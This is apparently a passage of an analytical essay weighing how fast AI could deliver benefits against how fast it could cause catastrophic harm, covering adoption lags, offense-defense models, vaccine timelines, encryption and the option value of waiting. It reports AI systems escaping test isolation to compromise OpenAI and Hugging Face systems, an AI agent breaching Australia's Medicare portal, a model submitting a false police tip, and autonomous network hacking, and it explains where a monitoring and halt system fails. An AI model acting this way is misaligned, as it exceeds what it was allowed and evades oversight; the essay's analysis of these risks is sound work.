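Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more and better researchers could make ten times as many. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing method derived from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. More intelligence could plausibly have shortened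 that delay. However, Amodei picked the example with hindsight and describes his forecasts as guesses.

Trials on people are probably the hardest wait to shorten. They often take years, and studies of long-term outcomes can take decades. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, because researchers need large studies to distinguish a small effect from chance. Under the usual statistical standards, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

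n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average share of patients who die during the trial and d is the difference between the treated and untreated groups. If a drug cuts deaths within a year from 20 to 18 percent, the trial needs about 6,200 patients in each group. If it cuts them to 10 percent, about 200 are enough.

A much better drug would therefore make trials smaller, cheaper and easier to fill, but researchers would still have to wait a year to see who survives. They could avoid that wait only if an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, reliably predicted survival. Amodei hopes AI will help find such signs, especially for drugs against ageing, but researchers would first have to show that they could be trusted. He also notes that regulators can move quickly when a product works well, as they did with the Covid vaccines.

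### How long adoption takes

An invention does little good until people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will take decades to come into wide use, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganize the work and change how they hired and trained people.

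*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured such delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. The table gives some of their results.

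| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies have spread faster. A technology's lag was about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later it was invented, which adds up to a reduction of two thirds over a century. The type of technology also matters. Fink and colleagues date the personal computer, the mobile phone and the electric car to the same year, but the electric car took more than twice as long to arrive as the other two.

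The shortest lags are probably underestimates, because the data on 4G end in 2023 and so leave out countries that adopt it later. Fink and colleagues also obtained plausible and precise estimates for only 57 percent of their country-technology pairs.

However, rich countries typically adopted new technologies 20 to 80 years earlier than the worldwide average, so that average overstates the wait for the first benefits. But the lag measures only how long a technology takes to reach a country. Widespread use may take much longer, as it did with electricity in factories.

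AI has spread much faster than any of the technologies in the table. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release because the internet was already in place. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn against reading too much into such numbers, because people can have access to a tool without using it much. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and use has surely deepened since.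 Still, although a billion users show that distribution is no longer much of an obstacle, they are not evidence that workplaces have changed.

There are good reasons to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that appeared accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help when the doctor has not yet noticed the problem. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn from crashes.

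The historical lags are therefore a poor guide to how quickly people can get access to AI, but a better guide to how quickly physical things that AI might help design will spread. WIPO reports that clean energy technologies have typically needed decades to reach 1 percent of their market. Nuclear power reached that share within 20 years in France, while a cleaner method of making iron took 60. Genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to regulatory approval.

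### What AI already builds quickly

Some construction is already very fast. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, into another programming language in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

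Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it has an interest in the story, but the new program is in daily use. Willison (2026), a programming blogger, notes that Anthropic added the program to its own coding tool in June and that "barely anyone noticed".

The rewrite was so fast partly because Bun already existed. Its developers had spent five years building the program and writing tests for it, which make more than a million checks of how it should behave. The AI could run these tests after each change to find out what was broken. The new version still introduced 19 known errors, all of which the team has fixed. Because the AI was recreating an existing program, the project is better evidence that AI can shorten recovery times than that it can speed up original work.

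Mathematics provides better examples of original work. In October 2026 AI at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is for computers. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that a computer had checked the proof and that researchers posted simpler ones within days. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent only from 3 to about 2.37. These proofs settled their questions almost at once, though turning them into something useful may take much longer.

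AI is also getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. Cheaper AI removes one obstacle to adoption, but it doesn't speed up clinical trials or construction.

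The results are more modest in laboratory work. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins meant to attach to particular targets, such as molecules involved in a disease. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. OpenAI said 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

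A success rate of 11 percent is good enough for this stage. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has about a 90 percent chance that at least one will bind. Failed designs cost little and hurt nobody. But binding is only an early step towards a medicine, which must also reach the right part of the body, do something useful there and not poison the patient. The later stages can't work the same way, because giving people 20 drugs in the hope that one is safe could harm them.

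Work done entirely on a computer can also be hard to speed up if nobody can check it automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Two versions of Claude reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but the models tended to settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. When a model writes a program that has a million tests, the tests correct these habits, but there is no equivalent for a research report.

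AI might overcome some of these weaknesses by improving itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. It calculates that this would require each one-point rise on an index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Its rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent, and the gain appears to be rising. The paper warns that even if the gain reaches the threshold, AI could become much better at AI research without improving as much at other work, and regulation could delay its use.

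### Which limits also slow harm

A limit that slows builders and attackers equally doesn't change the balance between them. The limits on construction must therefore slow benefits more than harm to support the claim that destruction outpaces construction.

For software, the main limit is how quickly someone can tell whether the code works. This limit is weak for attackers as well as developers, because attackers can test malicious code on their own copy of the target program. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. Nineteen errors in Bun could have caused trouble for many users, but an attacker who fails nineteen times and succeeds once may still achieve their goal.

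Medicine depends on experiments, which take as long for people who want to make a disease worse as for people who want to cure it. But a new drug then has to go through trials that show it is safe as well as effective, while a poisoner has no reason to look for side effects. If both projects need two years in the laboratory and the drug then needs five more in trials, the poison is ready five years earlier. This advantage is smaller for complicated weapons, which can fail without testing, as Aum Shinrikyo's difficulties suggest.

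Energy projects need factories, materials and land. So does any form of harm that requires a lot of new equipment, and a terrorist group will usually find it harder than a power company to buy machinery without attracting attention. But harm often requires no new equipment or infrastructure. For example, an attacker can cut off a city's electricity by disrupting the existing grid. WIPO found that technologies spread quickly when they can use existing infrastructure, and the same is likely true of attacks.

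Institutions change only when enough people agree, and better technology may do little to speed this up. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious. Amodei is also less confident about this area than about medicine. He hopes AI could help poor countries' economies grow by 20 percent a year, which would double them in under four years, but he calls this a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy.

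Consent and regulation are the limits that most clearly favour attackers. Eradicating smallpox needed every country's cooperation, but bringing it back would not. Laws restrain attackers too, for instance by restricting dangerous materials, but builders obey them even when nobody is checking. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would refuse to break laws or hurt people to get results sooner, so an AI willing to do these things would face fewer delays.

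Narayanan and Kapoor think that slow adoption holds back harm as well as benefit, because both come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. This is convincing for accidents, since a hospital that spends a year testing a sepsis tool before relying on it delays the benefits but also protects patients if the tool is bad. It is less convincing for sabotage, because one attacker can use AI without waiting for anyone else to reorganize their work. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and they accept that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

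People can relax rules that slow the delivery of new products, but not biological limits such as the time cells take to grow. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to reach 80 percent of cotton acreage in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process. Faster approval brings good products into use sooner but also leaves regulators less time to catch harmful ones.

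## How quickly AI could do catastrophic harm, and how quickly people could respond

Slow approval protects people only from harms that appear slowly enough for a regulator to catch. Some of the AI catastrophes researchers fear could unfold in hours or weeks, while others would take decades. Whether people could stop them depends on both how fast the harm grows and how quickly they respond.

### Catastrophes that build up slowly

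In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, which she defines as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On the *decisive* route, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, usually through the actions of an AI far more capable than people. On the *accumulative* route, smaller harms weaken society over time until an event triggers its collapse.

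Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040. In it, fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it much less able to withstand the next shock.

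As with the murky lake, such a loss looks slow if timed from the first damage but fast if timed from the start of the final collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how such a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is or how long the build-up or the collapse would last. If she is right about the order of events, though, people would have years to repair the damage before the trigger.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small improvements in AI. This is a clearer case of slow destruction because it needs no trigger. People influence these systems partly through votes and purchases, and partly because the systems need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, and a company needs staff, who could strike or resign. As AI replaces human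 labour and thought, institutions have less reason to serve people whose cooperation they no longer need.

Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. Companies that rely on AI instead of workers might grow rich enough to shape laws and public opinion, and the new laws might favour even more automation. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling, and each step could look like progress to the people who take it.

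If this happened over thirty years, it would be one of the greatest losses in history, but also one of the slower ones. It therefore counts against the general claim that AI would destroy faster than it builds. Amodei estimates that AI could deliver a century of medical progress well before those thirty years were over.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual scenarios, Kasirzadeh's and the one by Kulveit and colleagues, leave out opposition. They include feedback that makes the harm worse, but not feedback that slows or reverses it. People who lose jobs or political power may organize, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology. Jedlička also warns that such a struggle could itself be abrupt and destructive, and could begin before AI becomes very capable, because people would be reacting to what they expect.

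Jedlička is right that societies rarely drift for decades without resistance, but resistance can come too late to work. A strike loses its force once the employer can run the factory without workers, so on Kulveit and colleagues' account people become less able to respond as the harm grows. Gradual harm could also make it harder to agree that anything is wrong. Canada closed its northern cod fishery at least six years after the first warnings, even though a loss of fish is easier to measure than a loss of influence.

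### Routes that could be fast

The faster scenarios include loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers didn't intend and people can't stop it. Software can be copied in minutes, but the copies need computers to run on, and the system would need machines or people to affect the physical world. Its preparations might therefore take much longer than the final, visible stage.

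A small version of the problem has already occurred. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes security tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to target. The incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it shows that an AI system can cause harm outside a test before anyone decides to release it.

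An attack on infrastructure could also begin quickly. Losing electricity stops water pumps, payments and communications, often within hours. The total harm depends mostly on how long recovery takes, because a city can cope with a one-day blackout far better than a month-long one.

Engineered pandemics would probably take weeks or months to spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) mainly warns that AI will increase the number of people able to create a dangerous pathogen, which it puts at about 30,000 without AI's help. It argues that attackers have the advantage because one release could reach the whole world before an effective defence is ready. Attackers would first have to succeed in making the pathogen, which requires laboratory work even with AI advice.

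Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about automated warfare, in which AI systems on opposing sides react to each other so quickly that an accident escalates before anyone can intervene. A five-second trading pause helped end the 2010 flash crash because the exchange could stop everyone at once, but no one can pause both sides in a war.

### Why a late response can cost so much

How much harm a late response adds depends heavily on whether the harm grows steadily or keeps doubling. If it grows steadily, taking twice as long to respond doubles the harm. For example, if a leaking pipe poisons ten people a day, a 30-day response leaves 300 people ill and a 60-day response leaves 600.

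Now suppose that the number of victims doubles every three days, as it might with a contagious disease or a program that spreads between computers. After t days it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/3).

If the harm doubles every three days, it grows about 1,000-fold in 30 days and about a million-fold in 60, so taking 60 days to respond instead of 30 makes it about 1,000 times worse.

Harm can't keep doubling forever, because a disease runs out of people to infect and a malicious program runs out of vulnerable computers. People also change their behaviour long before a full remedy exists. For example, if isolation and travel limits stretch the doubling time from three days to six, the harm grows only 1,000-fold in 60 days, the same as if the remedy had arrived in half the time.

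Suppose the 60 days in this example consist of 40 days to notice the harm, 5 to decide what to do and 15 to prepare and distribute a remedy. Halving the last stage saves seven and a half days and makes the final harm about six times smaller. Halving the time to notice saves 20 days and makes it about a hundred times smaller. Better detection could therefore do far more good than a faster remedy, though only if detection is the slowest stage.

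AI can change faster than people can respond without people losing control, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). The paper compares the time between important changes in AI reaching deployment with the time needed to assess such a change and put adequate protection in place. Even when the first is shorter than the second, control can stay the same or improve, because the result also depends on how large the changes are, how much protection already exists and how much each response adds.

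Suppose AI capability rises by one unit every three months, and new safeguards take a year to develop but handle five more units than the last ones. Each year, protection grows by one unit more than capability. The danger is greatest just before an upgrade, when capability has risen by several units and protection hasn't changed. Safeguards that start with a margin of at least four units remain adequate throughout, but those that start with a margin of one fail within the first year, even though protection grows faster than capability in the long run.

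Nobody has a common scale for measuring capability and control, so Sienicki and Sienicki don't claim to know which is growing faster. Their argument also implies that a society can be badly protected against AI that isn't improving.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

AI gives new tools to both attackers and defenders, so a faster attack isn't necessarily more successful. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents models in which increased investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

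Their software model concerns *zero-days*, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Let N be the total number of flaws in a system, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If both search at random, the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker gets about 9 zero-days, because the two sides will rarely find the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker gets 25, the worst case for the defender. The number falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. Better tools on both sides therefore make the system less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that.

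A ground invasion works similarly. A small army can't cover a long border, so an attacker with an equally small army can mass its troops at a gap. If both armies are very large, few gaps remain, and defenders behind cover can usually hold off an equal force. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have fared better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because it could have extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border.

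The later stages of the software model offer the defender less safety if one zero-day is enough for an attack. If both sides put equal effort into finding 100 flaws, the expected number of zero-days doesn't fall below one until the defender has found 99 of the flaws. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. If they add flaws as fast as the defender finds the old ones, the defender never reaches that point. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour the defender.

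The model leaves out response time, because it treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. In reality, somebody has to write a repair and users have to install it. If each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws but the defender has repaired only 45 when the attack comes, the attacker has about 50 usable flaws instead of the 9 the model predicts.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasons for expecting defence to win eventually seem weaker for pathogens, which they leave to future work. A defender can find nearly all the flaws in a piece of software that doesn't change, but can't prepare a separate vaccine for every pathogen someone might design. Measures that work against many diseases at once, such as filtering indoor air, come closer to protecting against all of them. Without such measures, a single successful attack might be enough to cause a catastrophe, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

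Historical evidence hasn't settled whether new technology tends to favour attack or defence. Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that technology has seldom changed the balance much, citing a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that the lack of a trend is interesting but objects that deaths don't measure how easy it is to attack. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city, but leaders have not used them in war since 1945, partly because they fear retaliation. That fear offers little protection against accidents or against attackers who don't care whether they survive.

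### Repairing software

Even before AI could hack well, attackers were exploiting flaws in ordinary software faster than organizations fixed them. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took around 55 days to fix half of the flaws attackers were known to be using, counting from when a repair became available, while mass attacks typically began within about five days. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time attackers needed to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Attackers are probably faster now, because these figures predate AI that can find and exploit flaws without help.

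When defenders are this far behind, how quickly they repair a flaw matters more than how quickly attackers use it. If attackers use a flaw after five days and defenders repair it after 55, a typical system is exposed for 50 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises only to 54 days. Cutting the defenders' time to two weeks would reduce it to 13 days, even against the faster attackers.

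AI became much better at attacking whole networks in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a company network simulated by Britain's AI Security Institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

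The network was a serious test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experts had reviewed its security and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at it.

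But the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave it extra access at the start. No security team was watching the network either, so the test measured only how quickly the model can attack when nobody responds. Five hours is far too short to write and distribute a software fix, but it may be long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected computers.

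Results on real systems are more mixed. The security company Irregular tested the slightly older GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those in the "Elite" category.

Defenders may not have long to prepare. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security tasks leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the newer rate, task length would grow almost sixfold a year, compared with less than threefold at the older rate.

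Most attackers can't use the strongest models without safeguards, but they can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in its 2025 tests and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that they might not match the most recent jumps in capability as quickly. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which organizations with early access to strong AI can repair their systems before attackers catch up. OpenAI benefits if defenders buy its models, but its reasoning is sound as long as defenders use the time to make those repairs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already told organizations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

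### Replacing encryption

Encryption takes much longer to replace than most software. Banks, governments and messaging services still widely use methods that a large enough quantum computer could break. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. British guidance from 2025 gave organizations until 2035 to finish switching, because the old methods are built into systems ranging from websites to industrial equipment.

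In November 2026 Anthropic published results that one of its internal models had found about lattice problems, the mathematics behind the main replacements. One was a new quantum attack on some of these problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack doesn't break the new US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep switching. NIST said in December that it remained confident in its standards.

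That same week, separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use led US officials to urge a faster switch. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Because of these discoveries, organizations have less time to safely finish work that was due to take a decade, but the discoveries haven't caused a collapse of security.

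Waiting until an attack is possible would be too late, because attackers can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple inequality. Let X be the number of years a message must stay secret, Y the years needed to replace the encryption, and Z the years until someone can break it. Some secrets will leak if

X + Y > Z.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and has 15 years before attackers can break the old method. It will finish switching seven years before the old method is broken, but a record sent just before the switch has to remain secret until year 28, and attackers who copied it can read it from year 15. If an AI discovery shortens the 15 years to 10, the hospital will still switch in time to protect new records, but attackers will be able to read the old ones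 they copied five years earlier, and no later repair can make those copies secret again.

### Making vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed. Earlier vaccines had usually taken years, but Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January. By then, the virus had already spread around the world.

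The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to reduce this to 100 days, and the G7 governments endorsed the goal in 2021. Even that could be too long. Hendrycks and colleagues note that omicron, a later variant of the virus, reached about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing it. The goal also covers only getting a vaccine ready to authorize and produce in large quantities. Vaccinating billions of people would take much longer.

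AI could help to design a vaccine, but later stages took longer in 2020. Moderna gave the first volunteer its Covid-19 vaccine 65 days after the virus's genome was published. Trials, production and review took another 277 days before the United States authorized it. Even if AI had reduced those first 65 days to zero, the vaccine would have taken almost three times as long as the 100-day goal allows.

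Preparing before an outbreak could save much of the remaining time. Researchers can test vaccines against related viruses in advance, and governments can keep factories and trial sites ready. This helps most if the new pathogen resembles one researchers have prepared for, and a deliberate attacker might try to avoid such a resemblance. Until a vaccine is ready, isolation, masks and clean air can slow the doubling of cases. During the Covid-19 pandemic, such measures saved lives at great economic cost, but people did not follow them indefinitely.

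### Noticing what an AI system has done

A vaccine effort starts when doctors recognize an outbreak, but people can be late to recognize harm caused by an AI system. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

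In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reports in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that the police criticized a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam.

Neither harm was growing, so the delays did little damage. Something that doubled every three days would have grown a million-fold if it went unnoticed for two months, but it would also have been much easier to notice than one false tip among many. The two incidents show that companies can miss small misconduct, or fail to report it, for months. They are weaker evidence about a large attack, though its early stages might look just as small.

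At the other extreme, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can halt model output in one of the company's research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. Jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other alerts, the job stops unless staff confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

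If an attack moved as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest test run and monitoring raised an alert at the start, the 30-minute rule would stop it after about a tenth of the time it needed. But the 35 seconds start only when someone or something orders a halt, so the system's speed doesn't help if monitoring misses the attack. The system also works only on computers that OpenAI controls, so it can't stop a stolen copy of a model or an open-weight model running elsewhere.

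OpenAI can stop a job before it knows whether an alarm is real, because a false alarm usually wastes only some computing time. Governments can't do this with a city or a power grid. If closing a city costs a billion dollars a day, officials will want strong evidence first, and the harm may keep doubling while they gather it. Automatic shutdown is therefore most useful early, while the problem is still confined to a system that its owner can turn off with little loss.

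### Where AI can speed up the response

AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers when the defenders can do the whole job on computers they control. A company can use AI to search its own code for flaws before releasing it, drawing on code and design documents that an outsider lacks. AI can also monitor a network constantly and disconnect a suspicious computer within seconds, which gives an attacker less time to use an opening, though one opening may still be enough.

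AI helps less when other people have to act. It may write a software fix in minutes, but a hospital can't always restart its equipment in the middle of the day, and many owners of old devices never install updates. AI could also rewrite much of the software that uses old encryption, as it rewrote Bun in 11 days. But two banks can't change the encryption between them until both are ready, and some equipment needs new hardware.

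AI might design a vaccine as quickly as a pathogen, but only the vaccine has to pass safety trials. A released pathogen also spreads on its own, while people have to make, transport and inject every dose of vaccine. Using AI to spot an unusual disease a few weeks earlier could do more to close this gap than using it to design the vaccine a few weeks faster, because officials can begin to slow the spread before a vaccine exists.

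Gradual disempowerment leaves far more time for a response, but AI may do little to speed up that response. AI can measure how many decisions people have handed over to machines and help people organize, but they have to decide for themselves how much influence they want to keep. If the AI that informs this debate comes from the companies whose power is in dispute, it might even delay agreement.

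## Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

If people fail to stop a harm in time, they may still be able to repair it. Acting too early is then a serious but recoverable mistake. The case for waiting is much stronger if nobody can repair the harm, as long as people use the time to learn something or build better protection.

### Degrees of irreversibility

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. In practice, irreversibility depends on how much a repair would cost and how long it would take.

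People can rebuild the buildings of a bombed city at a cost and can restore a murky lake only slowly, but they cannot reverse a death or the extinction of a species. One event can cause more than one of these kinds of loss. If farmers clear an old forest, a new one may eventually grow there and look the same, but the OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that its ecological features will differ.

Permanence makes a serious harm worse by making it last, but it isn't by itself a reason for great caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein points out, but it doesn't call for special precautions. Sunstein adds that some things, such as a species of tiger, are valuable in a different way from money. That explains why compensation for their loss seems inadequate, but it doesn't determine how much people should give up to prevent it.

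### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can go wrong when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. Arrow and Fisher's example was a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to loggers. If they preserve it and later find that the timber is worth more, they can still let the loggers in, but they can't bring the forest back once it has been logged. Preservation therefore has an option value in addition to its other benefits.

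The same reasoning applies to a government that has to decide whether to allow a powerful AI system into wide use. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the system is safe, in which case deployment is worth 100. There is a 30 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case deployment causes a loss of 150 that nobody can undo. Deploying now is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.

This is more than zero, so a simple cost-benefit analysis recommends deployment. But suppose the government could instead wait for one period and learn whether the system is safe, and the delay would cost 10 percent of the value. It would then deploy only a safe system, so waiting is worth

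0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 0 = 63.

Waiting is better by 38, even though the calculation assumes no risk aversion. The whole advantage comes from being able to accept the good outcome and refuse the bad one.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to business investment in 1994. A firm that builds a factory can't get all its money back, so it gives up the chance to wait and see whether prices fall. They count that lost chance as part of the cost of building. Fisher (1997) argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is equivalent to the one he had developed with Arrow. The OECD chapter cites later work showing that the two are related but distinct.

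The two approaches give different option values in the AI example. On Dixit and Pindyck's approach, the option to wait is worth 63 − 25 = 38, the improvement over the best decision available today. On Arrow and Fisher's approach, the government has already decided to wait, and the option value is the amount that learning adds to that decision. Waiting without learning would be worth 22.5, so the option value is 63 − 22.5 = 40.5. The difference of 2.5 is the value lost by waiting without learning anything. On both approaches, as Fisher stresses, postponing a decision is valuable only because the decision maker expects to learn.

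The table shows what happens to the example when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 63 | Wait |
| People can undo the harm for 20 | 64 | 63 | Deploy now |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 25 | 22.5 | Deploy now |
| Waiting teaches nothing but cuts the chance of harm to 20 percent | 25 | 45 | Wait |
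| Delay destroys 70 percent of the value | 25 | 21 | Deploy now |

If people can repair the harm with resources worth 20, a mistake leads to a loss of 20 instead of 150, and deploying now is slightly better than waiting. Waiting becomes better once the repair takes more than about 23. A slow repair can be as bad as one that uses many resources. Suppose the repair uses no resources, but the harm causes a loss of 5 a year until the repair is complete. If the repair takes four years, the total loss is 20 and deploying now is better. If it takes six years, the loss is 30 and waiting is better, because waiting is worth 63 and deploying now is worth 61.

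If waiting teaches nothing, the government faces the same gamble one period later, with everything worth 10 percent less. But when delay is this cheap, even a small chance of learning is enough to justify it. If q is the chance that waiting reveals the truth, and otherwise it reveals nothing, then waiting is worth

22.5 + 40.5 × q,

which is more than 25 whenever q is above about 6 percent. If the delay cost half the value instead of a tenth, q would have to be above 56 percent.

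Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test wrongly passes one harmful system in five and wrongly fails one safe system in five. Waiting for its result is then worth about 42, less than the 63 for a perfect test but still more than deploying now.

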